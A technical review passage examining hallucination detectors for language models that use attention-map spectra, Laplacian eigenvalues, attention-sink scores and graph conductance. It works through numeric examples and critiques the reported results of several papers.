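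Early convergence helps only if stubborn errors settle differently from correct answers. The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe resemble correct recall, so some stable errors may show neither too much change nor too little. To detect such errors, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* adds random noise to the input embeddings and measures how sharply the model's gradients grow, on the hypothesis that memorised errors are more fragile than robust facts. "Flat" in the title refers to the shape of the loss around an answer, not to a flat spectrum. The method outperformed detectors that use entropy or internal representations, which suggests that adding noise can expose errors that the model's ordinary hidden states don't reveal.

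## Computing the spectrum of an attention map

Another group of detectors works on attention maps instead of hidden states, and several use features their designers call eigenvalues. As in the earlier two-token example, the eigenvalues of a causal attention map are just its diagonal entries, so they carry less information than the word "spectrum" suggests.

### Eigenvalues of a causal map

The eigenvalues of a matrix A are the numbers λ for which the determinant of A − λI is zero. For a causal map of n tokens, this condition becomes

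[A(1,1) − λ] × [A(2,2) − λ] × … × [A(n,n) − λ] = 0

and its solutions are the self-attention weights A(i,i). How a token divides the rest of its attention among earlier tokens has no effect on the eigenvalues.

Three invented maps of four tokens show the range of possibilities:

| | Each token attends only to itself | Each token spreads its attention evenly | Each token attends only to the first |
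|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Eigenvalues | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Singular values | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.27, 0.58, 0.31, 0.18 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so one eigenvalue is always 1. A perfectly flat eigenvalue spectrum therefore requires every token to attend only to itself.

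Eigenvalues can also be the same for some very different attention maps. Suppose each token after the first attends only to the token just before it. The diagonal entries, which are the eigenvalues, are again 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as when every token attends to the first. The singular values differ, because they are 1.41, 1, 1 and 0 for this map and 2, 0, 0 and 0 when every token attends to the first.

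### Flat rows and flat spectra

"Flat attention" can mean that each row spreads its weight evenly over many tokens, or that the matrix has a flat spectrum. A matrix can have either property without the other, which is clearest when there is no causal mask. In the four-token identity matrix, each row puts all its weight on one token, so the rows are as peaked as possible, but the spectrum is flat because all four singular values are 1. If every entry is 1/4 instead, the rows are perfectly flat but identical, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value and its spectrum is as steep as possible.

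The singular values of an attention map depend on how much its rows differ from one another. Peaked rows give a flat spectrum when they attend to different tokens and a steep one when they all attend to the same token. A measure of how diffuse each row is, such as its entropy, therefore can't replace a measure of the spectrum.

### The attention score in LLM-Check

In 2024, Sriramanan and colleagues proposed an attention score alongside their hidden score. For each head, they average the logarithms of the diagonal entries, and then they add up the results for all heads in a layer:

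head score = [log A(1,1) + … + log A(n,n)] / n

The head score is the logarithm of the attention map's determinant, divided by the number of tokens. It needs no eigenvalue computation, and scoring all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per text. The score is 0 for pure self-attention and −0.79 for the evenly spread map. For attention to the first token it would be minus infinity, but softmax never produces an exact zero. If the last three tokens each put a weight of 0.001 on themselves, the score is −5.2. The logarithm makes the score very sensitive to tiny weights, since a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers it as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

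Dividing by n doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Evenly spread attention scores −3.6 for 100 tokens and −5.9 for 1,000, because in a longer text each token's attention is divided among more earlier tokens on average.

On FAVA-Annotation, the attention score reached AUROCs of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B, 0.717 with Vicuna-7B and 0.682 with Llama-3-8B, well above the hidden score's 0.57 to 0.58. These results are for the best layer, and Sriramanan and colleagues report that the attention score's performance varies much more between layers than the hidden score's. The advantage also depended on the texts. On RAGTruth summaries written by Llama-2-7B itself, the attention score fell to 0.542. On truthful texts into which a language model had inserted errors, it reached 0.696 with Llama-2-7B, below the 0.770 of an entropy score computed from output probabilities alone.

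### Eigenvalues of the attention graph

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each attention map as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose weighted edges are attention weights. From it they compute a Laplacian, a matrix that graph theorists use to study how well a network is connected. They hypothesise that hallucination involves a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens. Their method, LapEigvals, starts from the average attention that token i receives from itself and every later token:

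d(i) = [A(i,i) + A(i+1,i) + … + A(n,i)] / (n − i + 1)

The division corrects for the fact that early tokens have more tokens after them. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D has the values d(i) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It also has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries:

Laplacian eigenvalue(i) = d(i) − A(i,i)

Take an invented head with the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1):

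| Token | Average attention received | Self-attention | Laplacian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A large eigenvalue belongs to a token that receives more attention from later tokens, on average, than it gives itself. Each eigenvalue depends only on one column average and one diagonal entry, so two heads that connect their tokens in different ways can have the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore have little to do with bottlenecks, unlike the smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues of an undirected graph, which show whether the graph nearly falls into separate parts.

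LapEigvals keeps the k largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer. With k = 100, this gives 32 layers × 32 heads × 100 = 102,400 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression probe learns whether high or low values of each indicate hallucination.

Before training the probe, the researchers tested whether each head's features differed between hallucinated and other answers, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 91% of heads showed a difference at p < 0.05 in their Laplacian eigenvalues, compared with 80% for the log-determinant of the attention map. The share of heads showing a difference was higher for the Laplacian eigenvalues in all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

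That comparison favours the Laplacian unfairly. The researchers took the ten largest eigenvalues of each head and counted each one as a separate example, while the log-determinant supplied only one value per answer. Ten times as many observations produce smaller p-values even if the groups are no further apart, and ten eigenvalues from the same answer are not independent observations. The AUROC values are better evidence. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out answers:

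| Features | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, no training | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Log-determinant of each head | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Largest attention eigenvalues | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

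Training gives by far the largest gain. On TriviaQA, the same diagonal entries score 0.532 in a fixed formula and 0.842 in a trained classifier that takes one log-determinant per head and can weight the heads separately. Switching to the Laplacian adds another 0.047. Summing over heads evidently discards most of the signal, perhaps because the values from different heads shift in opposite directions and cancel out.

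LapEigvals was the best method in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. Three of its four losses were on TruthfulQA, where the test set has at most 164 answers, and the fourth was by 0.001. The researchers report the best of several values of k, which may slightly favour the two eigenvalue methods over the log-determinant, which has no k. But this can't explain the whole lead, because in a separate test on TriviaQA, LapEigvals with k = 5 beat the attention eigenvalues with k = 100. Using all layers beat using the best single layer in every case.

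The probes transferred well between some datasets and badly between others. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.818 on NQ-Open, almost as much as one trained on NQ-Open itself (0.827). Both datasets contain short factual questions. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the TriviaQA probe scored 0.702, compared with 0.830 for a probe trained on CoQA. On TruthfulQA it scored only 0.522, compared with 0.829 for a probe trained on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.529 and 0.631 on the other datasets. LapEigvals beat the log-determinant and the attention eigenvalues in all 20 transfers among the other five datasets, but in only 2 of the 10 transfers to or from TruthfulQA.

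A trained LapEigvals probe can't be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads, because its input would have a different size. To test LapEigvals across models, *CHORD* (2026) converts the features to a common format. It makes each attention map symmetric, so that the link between two tokens has the same weight in both directions, and then keeps the smallest nontrivial eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Unlike the original features, these eigenvalues are not diagonal entries of the Laplacian. They are closer to the bottleneck idea that inspired LapEigvals, but they are a different measurement, so results for this version don't show how well the original features transfer.

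### Attention sinks

In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), two of whom worked on LapEigvals, propose a simpler explanation of why that method works. They point out that d(i) is the sink score, which researchers already use to find attention sinks, tokens that draw a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. The Laplacian eigenvalue is therefore the sink score minus self-attention. The strongest sink is usually the marker at the beginning of the text. Earlier work suggests that sinks help the model by giving a head somewhere to direct its attention when it has little to contribute.

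The first token's self-attention is always 1, so by this identity its Laplacian eigenvalue can never be above 0, however strong a sink it is. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence. In the four-token example, the first token has the highest sink score (0.60) and the lowest Laplacian eigenvalue (−0.40). If k is 2, LapEigvals keeps the values for tokens 2 and 3 and drops the value for the first token, which is the main sink.

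The new method, SinkProbe, keeps the k largest sink scores of each head, which in this example belong to tokens 1 and 2, and passes them to a logistic regression. Binkowski and colleagues tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, and excluded answers that ran past the length limit or that the judge couldn't verify. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven datasets for three of the models:

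| Features | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, no training | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.688 |
| Log-determinant of each head | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.793 |
| Largest attention eigenvalues | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Attention to response versus prompt | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| Topological divergence | 0.786 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
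| Largest sink scores | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

SinkProbe was the best method in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the Laplacian eigenvalues in 26. Its lead over the eigenvalues is typically about 0.02, which is often no larger than the standard deviation between the five cross-validation folds, but a lead in 26 of 28 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results are strong evidence that the signal doesn't come from the spectrum. A plain average of the attention each token receives does better than the eigenvalues, and subtracting self-attention, the step that turns sink scores into eigenvalues, appears to lose information. The graph theory behind LapEigvals led to useful features but isn't needed to explain them.

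The evidence that sinks themselves carry the signal is weaker. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so attention to a sink reduces the attention left for other tokens, and every feature in the table changes along with the others. Binkowski and colleagues argue that the log-determinant depends on sinks for this reason. But a token can also have low self-attention without a sink, because it attends to its neighbour or spreads its attention evenly. Attention to the response as a share of total attention, which is not a sink score, averages only 0.004 less than SinkProbe on Mistral-Nemo. On UMWP, a set of mathematics problems, the log-determinant beat SinkProbe by 0.809 to 0.757 with Llama-3.2-3B. The paper includes no experiment combining sink scores with self-attention, which would show whether either adds anything to the other.

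High sink scores don't always indicate sinks, either. The last token has no tokens after it, so its sink score is just its attention to itself. If it attends only to itself, it gets the maximum score of 1 although no other token attends to it. Other tokens near the end have scores averaged over very few rows, so they can also rank high without being sinks. This complicates the paper's finding that the highest-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt, while those from third place onwards are increasingly in the response, especially on GSM8K. However, the top-ranked tokens are mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer formatting, which fits the usual description of sinks.

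A few strong sinks seem to carry most of the signal, since performance rises steeply as k goes from 2 to 5 and then mostly levels off. But they may not be enough, because the best k was 50 or 100 in 22 of the 28 combinations. For a short question and answer, the 100 largest scores include most of the tokens, so the probe receives nearly complete information about where attention goes.

The effect of a sink also depends on its value vector. A head's output is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Many sinks have short value vectors, so attending to them changes the output little. Binkowski and colleagues compared the size of the head outputs in hallucinated and other answers and found that the difference tended to peak in the middle layers that the probe relied on most. They infer that the useful sinks are those with long value vectors, but the match fails in some layers,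 and they note that it doesn't establish a cause. They also don't report whether hallucinated answers have stronger or weaker sinks overall. This can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy, because the probe can give a positive weight to one sink score and a negative weight to another.

It isn't even clear whether the older attention score is higher or lower for hallucinated answers. Binkowski and colleagues describe it as lower, but Sriramanan and colleagues' flow chart flags scores above a threshold.

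### A spectrum corrected for sinks

Singular values use the whole attention map, not just its diagonal, but sinks distort them. If all n tokens attend only to the first, the largest singular value is √n and the rest are 0, so it grows with the length of the text although the head copies the same vector everywhere. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, correct for this by weighting each token by how much attention it receives. They call the result the token difference operator. With μ(j) as the average of column j over all n rows, one can compute its eigenvalues from the symmetric matrix

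S(j,k) = [A(1,j) × A(1,k) + … + A(n,j) × A(n,k)] / [n × √(μ(j) × μ(k))]

The largest eigenvalue is always 1. It corresponds to a pattern with the same value at every token, which any attention map leaves unchanged. The others lie between 0 and 1 and show how well differences between tokens survive the attention step. Viganò and colleagues summarise the spectrum by its participation ratio:

participation ratio = [λ(1) + … + λ(n)]² / (n × [λ(1)² + … + λ(n)²])

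The ratio is 1 for a flat spectrum and 1/n if only one eigenvalue is nonzero. The four-token maps score 1.00 for pure self-attention, 0.56 for evenly spread attention and 0.25 for attention to the first token. The map in which each token attends to the previous one scores 0.75, so this spectrum separates it from the sink map, which has the same eigenvalues.

The weighting correction matters most for heads that combine a sink with other connections. Suppose each of 100 tokens puts half its weight on the first token and half on itself. The head still passes on a different vector for each token. The participation ratio computed from the ordinary squared singular values is only 0.04, close to the 0.01 of a pure sink. With the correction, it is 0.98.

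To see whether real heads behave this way, Viganò and colleagues measured every head of LLaMA-3.1-8B on 200 inputs. The ordinary spectrum, the log-determinant and the entropy of the attention weights all varied strongly with the sink score. The corrected spectrum depended on it much less and matched the variety of the head's output more closely. Of all the measures, the entropy of the Laplacian's diagonal was the least related to sinks. This need not contradict SinkProbe, because the entropy summarises the whole diagonal while LapEigvals keeps only its largest entries. Subtracting self-attention also removes most of the effect of the first token, the strongest sink.

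Viganò and colleagues built an uncertainty score on the corrected spectrum, called SAUQ (Spectral Attention Uncertainty Quantification). It uses one head from each layer in the middle third of the model, chosen without labels for its high participation ratio among the generated tokens. At each new token t, it updates a confidence value:

c(t) = 0.2 × p(t) + 0.8 × s(t) × c(t−1)

Here p(t) is the probability the model assigned to the token, and s(t) is the participation ratio of the chosen head. The score averages −log c(t) over the response in each layer and takes the highest average. If s(t) is close to 0, c(t) is about 0.2 × p(t), and SAUQ ranks responses almost exactly as perplexity does. A fair evaluation therefore measures how much SAUQ improves on perplexity.

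The main tests use Llama-3.1-8B and measure the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality of the responses rises as a user discards the most uncertain ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative if the score tends to discard the better responses. The table gives averages over four question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets:

| Method | Question answering | Summarization |
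|---|---|---|
| Attention score of Sriramanan and colleagues | 0.083 | −0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.296 | 0.456 |
| Average token entropy | 0.372 | 0.446 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers (best version) | 0.421 | 0.386 |
| SAUQ formula with Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.328 | 0.410 |
| SAUQ formula with log-determinants | 0.328 | 0.417 |
| SAUQ | 0.383 | 0.507 |
| SAUQ, ordinary spectrum of generated tokens only | 0.414 | 0.376 |

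SAUQ had the best average on summarization, but the gain comes mostly from one dataset. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, it scored 0.592 against 0.507 for perplexity. On XSum, a set of news articles, the scores were closer, at 0.421 and 0.405. The choice of spectrum matters on this task, since replacing the corrected spectrum with Laplacian eigenvalues or log-determinants lowered the summarization average below perplexity's.

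On question answering, SAUQ did worse than both sampling ten answers and a version of SAUQ that uses only the uncorrected spectrum of the generated tokens. On TriviaQA, average token entropy scored 0.566 and SAUQ 0.291. Viganò and colleagues describe SAUQ as a complement to output probabilities, most useful when a model must keep track of details in a long text. The results are consistent with that, but two summarization datasets are limited evidence for a claim about long texts.

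SAUQ also has a fixed polarity. A steep spectrum, in which attention is concentrated in a few directions, always lowers the confidence value, even though other studies report flatter attention spectra in hallucinated text.

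## Checking whether flat or diffuse attention goes with hallucination

Studies that associate hallucination with flat, diffuse or noisy attention use those words for different measurements. Some measure how flat the rows or spectrum of the attention map are, and others measure how the energy of the hidden states spreads over patterns derived from the map.

### Hidden-state energy over an attention graph

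*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* makes the boldest version of the claim, describing hallucination as a state in which the model's attention "becomes noise". It computes its scores from A, the average of a layer's attention maps. The method symmetrizes A to get W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2, then forms the Laplacian L = D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums.

The eigenvectors of L are the modes of the graph, and each assigns a value to every token. Modes with small eigenvalues change little between strongly linked tokens, while modes with large eigenvalues change sharply. If e(m) is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along mode m, and λ(m) is that mode's eigenvalue, then

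spectral entropy = −[e(1) log e(1) + … + e(N) log e(N)]

smoothness = 1 − [e(1) λ(1) + … + e(N) λ(N)] / λ(N)

where λ(N) is the largest eigenvalue. The paper reports higher entropy and lower smoothness for hallucinated output.

In a two-token example, the tokens are linked by a weight w and their hidden states are the single numbers 3 and 1. The modes are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2w. The total squared length of 10 splits into 8 and 2 between these modes, so the spectral entropy is 0.50 and the smoothness is 0.8. If the second hidden state changes from 1 to −1, the two shares swap, so the smoothness drops to 0.2 but the entropy stays at 0.50.

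The weight w cancels out of both formulas, so with two tokens, attention could become much stronger or weaker without affecting either score. A change in the hidden states alone can also flatten the energy. In longer texts the modes do depend on attention, but a change in these scores still isn't evidence that attention became noisier. Massive activations make the scores even harder to interpret, because if one token supplies nearly all the squared length, the shares mostly describe that token's place in the graph.

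The main test used 1,000 tool calls per model from a public function-calling dataset. A call was hallucinated if it was well formed but wrong, for example because it named a function that doesn't exist. These are the results for single scores chosen to catch as many errors as possible:

| Model | Score | Hallucinated calls caught | Calls flagged | Precision | Precision if every call is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
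| Llama 3.1 8B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 213 of 217 | about 900 | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Entropy, layer 3 | 196 of 207 | about 890 | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Smoothness, layer 7 | 156 of 200 | 390 | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The detector achieves 98.2% recall on Llama by flagging about 90% of all calls, including some 690 of the 783 valid ones. Its AUROC is 0.541. Only 4 of the roughly 100 calls it doesn't flag are hallucinated (about 4%, compared with 22% of all calls), so the score can pick out a small group of fairly safe calls. These results don't support the paper's claim of near-perfect detection or its description of Llama's errors as "spectrally catastrophic".

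The less publicised results are better. Qwen's score caught 78% of the errors while flagging 39% of the calls. Llama got 61% of the financial requests wrong, and a combination of three features caught 86% of those errors with 81% precision, but it also flagged about a third of the valid calls.

Sets of five features reached AUROCs of 0.845 for Llama, 0.875 for Qwen and 0.900 for Mistral. The best set for Llama combines a measure of how well connected the graph is with the share of energy in the upper half of the modes at four late layers. It includes neither entropy nor smoothness.

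According to the paper, the author used a held-out set to choose the score, layer, direction and threshold. But the results cover all 1,000 calls and all 217 of Llama's hallucinations, so none of that sample was left for calibration, and the paper describes no other sample. If the author chose the settings on the test data, the results are too high. Four scores in each of 32 layers make 128 features and about 265 million possible sets of five, so the best set would look good partly by luck. Because the author could also choose the direction, the results can't establish that hallucination always raises entropy.

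### Eigenvalues and the gaps between them

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, builds the same kind of Laplacian but uses only its eigenvalues, so the hidden states play no part. The method, Free-Energy Signatures, borrows its formulas from physics. It gives each eigenvalue a share

p(k) = exp(−β λ(k)) / [exp(−β λ(1)) + … + exp(−β λ(n))]

and computes the entropy of the shares for 20 values of β. When β is close to 0, all shares are nearly equal whatever the spectrum looks like. When β is large, only the smallest eigenvalues count.

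On 200 correct and 200 hallucinated HaluEval items, Llama-3-8B had higher entropy at large β for the hallucinated ones. The entropy is then high when several eigenvalues are close to zero, which happens when a graph nearly splits into weakly linked groups. With β = 10, for example, the eigenvalues 0, 0.1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.58, while 0, 1 and 1 give 0.001. This is a different property from a flat spectrum, and the finding suggests poorly connected attention, whether or not any single token spreads its attention widely.

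Khazem also examines the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. The spacing ratio is the smaller of two adjacent gaps divided by the larger. It averages about 0.54 in large random symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues tend not to lie close together, and about 0.39 when eigenvalues fall independently. The ratio separated artificial matrices of these two kinds with an AUROC of 0.994, but the test didn't involve a language model, so this result isn't evidence about hallucination.

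Across six real models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the eigenvalue spacing ratio averaged 0.52 for correct HaluEval answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones. The difference appeared in every model. But the reported standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 describe variation between models, so they don't show how well the ratio separates individual answers. The ratio also doesn't measure flatness. The eigenvalues 101, 102, 103 and 104 are nearly equal, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 are not, yet both sets have the same spacing ratio.

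Khazem obtains a score without training by measuring how far the pattern of eigenvalues departs from that of random matrices. The score had an average AUROC of 0.71 over six models and six datasets. Hallucinated answers departed further than correct ones on the four question-answering datasets, but the reverse was true on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Khazem suggests that sound step-by-step reasoning gives attention more structure, and proposes using labelled data to decide, for each task, whether a larger departure indicates a hallucinated or a correct answer.

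A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on this score's AUROC, but the bound is too low to be useful. It is the difference between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the highest possible score, minus a correction for sample size. The measured fraction is between 0.06 and 0.31, so even with unlimited data the bound is at most 0.31, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A probe trained on the full set of features averaged 0.763. A probe on four graph features, including smoothness and spectral entropy, averaged 0.739, and a reduced version of LapEigvals with ten eigenvalues per layer averaged 0.698. Some other figures are hard to reconcile with these. The ablation tests give 0.798 for the same features over the same 36 combinations of model and dataset. A probe trained on Llama-3-8B averaged 0.840 on MATH-500 when applied to five other models, well above the 0.683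 for probes trained and tested on the same model, although transfer normally lowers performance. These results need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

### Rows compared with even attention

Diffuse attention in the ordinary sense is a property of rows. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each row is from perfectly even attention, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a row over T tokens,

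divergence = log T − entropy of the row

An even row scores 0, and a row with all its weight on one token scores log T. The row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94 and a divergence of 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45. The maximum increases with context length, from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000. The score also does not depend on which tokens receive the attention, so a head that attends only to a sink scores the same as one that attends only to the relevant name.

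Van Dijk expects errors at both ends of the scale. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may not know where to attend and spread its attention evenly, while a model that is confidently wrong may concentrate on misleading tokens. The method therefore averages the divergence over the answer tokens for each head and lets a logistic regression learn how to use the results. These are its AUROC values:

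| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA results come from only 216 samples. On TriviaQA, the simpler row measure did about as well as LapEigvals, which reached 0.836 with the same Llama model in its own study. Van Dijk also checked that prompt and answer lengths alone could not predict correctness on TriviaQA.

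In an ablation on TriviaQA, using each head's highest divergence instead of its average lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. This shows only that the signal extends over many tokens, although Van Dijk interprets it as a sign of "consistent attention diffusion". A probe that associates errors with diffuse attention in some heads and concentrated attention in others could produce the same result. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights didn't hurt performance, so the information in many heads overlaps.

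*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) offers further evidence that attention statistics help detect hallucination, but again doesn't show whether flat or diffuse attention goes with it. It tests small models that judge whether a source text supports a finished answer. Adding attention statistics significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and never significantly reduced it.

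### Attention to images

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens that represent patches of it, and they can attend to these tokens as they generate text. When a model mentions an object that isn't in the image, researchers can check how its attention was distributed over the image.

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how diffuse MiniGPT-4's attention was as it captioned 500 photographs. For each image token, they took the largest weight that any head in a layer gave it, then computed the entropy of these values over the image. Entropy was significantly higher for hallucinated words than for words naming objects that were in the photograph. Every head also gave less total attention to the image when the word was hallucinated.

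The measure can be high even if no head is diffuse, because it takes each image token's largest weight across the heads. Suppose two heads each put all their attention on a different image token. Both tokens then have a largest weight of 1, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling, and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. The measure therefore partly reflects disagreement between heads. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) studies that disagreement directly and finds that the hallucination rate rises with it.

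The reported significance level, p < 0.001, gives little information about how well the entropy would work as a detector, since a small difference can be significant in a large sample. Yang and colleagues also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements, although they describe the two groups of words as independent.

Other results point towards concentrated attention. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports that a few uninformative image tokens can monopolise attention over many generation steps, whatever the model is describing. Many of these tokens have no massive activations, so a search for large hidden-state values would miss them.

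Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, look at whether attention changes abruptly between neighbouring patches of the image. Their measure compares each weight with those around it. Along a line of tokens, the comparison is

(next weight) − 2 × (this weight) + (previous weight)

If the attention weights in a row are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the second differences at the two middle positions are both 0. If the same weights are reordered as 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the second differences are −0.5 and 0.3. The entropy is the same for both orders, so a row can be both diffuse and jagged. Evidence of rapid fluctuation therefore neither supports nor contradicts a claim about diffuse attention.

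In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly says that a cricket bat is under the batter's body, even though its attention to the image stays high throughout. The attention is most jagged at a middle layer, where the probability of the wrong answer starts to climb. It is least jagged at the only later layer where the correct answer becomes more probable than the wrong one again. Across a set of hallucinated answers, the least jagged layer favoured the correct answer in 43% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most attention to the image. These figures compare layers within wrong answers, so they don't show that wrong answers have more jagged attention than correct ones.

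Cao and colleagues took the idea from work on text-only models, where errors often came with sharp peaks and abrupt shifts in attention. Averaging over the whole row can hide such local changes.

### Conductance and bottlenecks

Dahlem and colleagues argue that attention can fail by being either too confined or too diffuse, and they use one quantity to detect both failures. They treat an attention map as a network in which every token appears twice, once as a reader that gives attention and once as a source that receives it. The attention weight A(i, j) links reader i to source j.

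Now divide the network into two groups. The volume of a group is the sum, over its members, of the weights of their links, and

conductance of the division = weight of the links between the groups / volume of the smaller group

The head's conductance φ is the lowest value over all possible divisions. It is low when some group exchanges little attention with the rest, which Dahlem and colleagues call a bottleneck.

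Here are the values for three maps of two tokens:

| | Each token attends only to itself | Each token spreads its attention evenly | Each token attends only to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0), (1, 0) |
| Conductance φ | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Second singular value σ | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Average row entropy | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

In the middle column, the best division puts both copies of token 1 in one group and both copies of token 2 in the other. The only link between the groups has weight 0.5. The second group has a volume of 1.5, because its reader has links with a total weight of 1 and its source has one link of weight 0.5. So the conductance is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

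Searching all divisions of a long text is impractical, but the Cheeger inequality ties conductance to a number that is easy to compute. Divide each column of the attention map by the square root of its sum, and call the result M. Its largest singular value is always 1. If σ is the next one, then

φ² / 2 ≤ 1 − σ ≤ 2φ

For the even map, the inequality becomes 0.06 ≤ 0.42 ≤ 0.67. The right-hand side holds because, when a division has few links between its groups, attention hardly alters a pattern that is nearly constant within each group, and this pushes σ towards 1. A σ close to 1 guarantees a bottleneck somewhere in the network. In the experiments, Dahlem and colleagues estimate φ by ordering the tokens by the singular vectors for σ and testing the divisions along that order.

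They describe low conductance as "over-concentrated" and high conductance as diffuse, but these labels can mislead. Conductance is low when attention is confined to separate groups of tokens. A head in which every token attends to the first token is as concentrated as possible, yet it has the highest conductance in the table.

Their own model of a bottleneck is an example of this. If each token attends only to the last w tokens, cutting an n-token text in the middle gives a conductance of at most 2w/n, which approaches zero as the text gets longer.

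Perfectly even attention differs in that its conductance is at least 1/5 wherever the text is divided. If a text of n tokens is divided after token t, and u = 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n, the links between the two groups have a total weight of t × u, and the earlier group has a volume of t × (2 + u). When the earlier group is the smaller one, the conductance is u / (2 + u). Then t is at most n/2, so u is at least 1/2 and the conductance is at least 1/5. A similar argument gives the same lower bound when the later group is smaller.

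The share of real attention heads below this limit varied by model, from 18–19% in GPT-2 to 45–63% in Pythia-160M and 80–82% in the decoder of Flan-T5. A conductance that is normal for one model can therefore be unusual for another, for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

### Opposite directions on two datasets

In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers in HaluEval had much lower conductance than factual ones, with averages 2.6 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = −2.6). On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, hallucinated answers had slightly higher conductance (d = +0.3). If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.58.

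The average entropy of the attention rows barely separated the classes on HaluEval, with a d of 0.04, or an AUROC of about 0.51. The two-token maps with the lowest and highest conductance show how this can happen. Both have an entropy of 0, because row entropy doesn't depend on whether different tokens attend to the same places.

The HaluEval result also fits the claim about flat spectra better than the word "over-concentrated" suggests. Low conductance goes with a high σ, which means the second singular value is closer to the first, so the top of the spectrum of M is flatter for hallucinated answers. Khazem found more near-zero Laplacian eigenvalues on the same dataset, which is consistent with this because they also indicate weakly linked groups. On MedHallu, σ is slightly lower for hallucinated answers, so the top of the spectrum is steeper.

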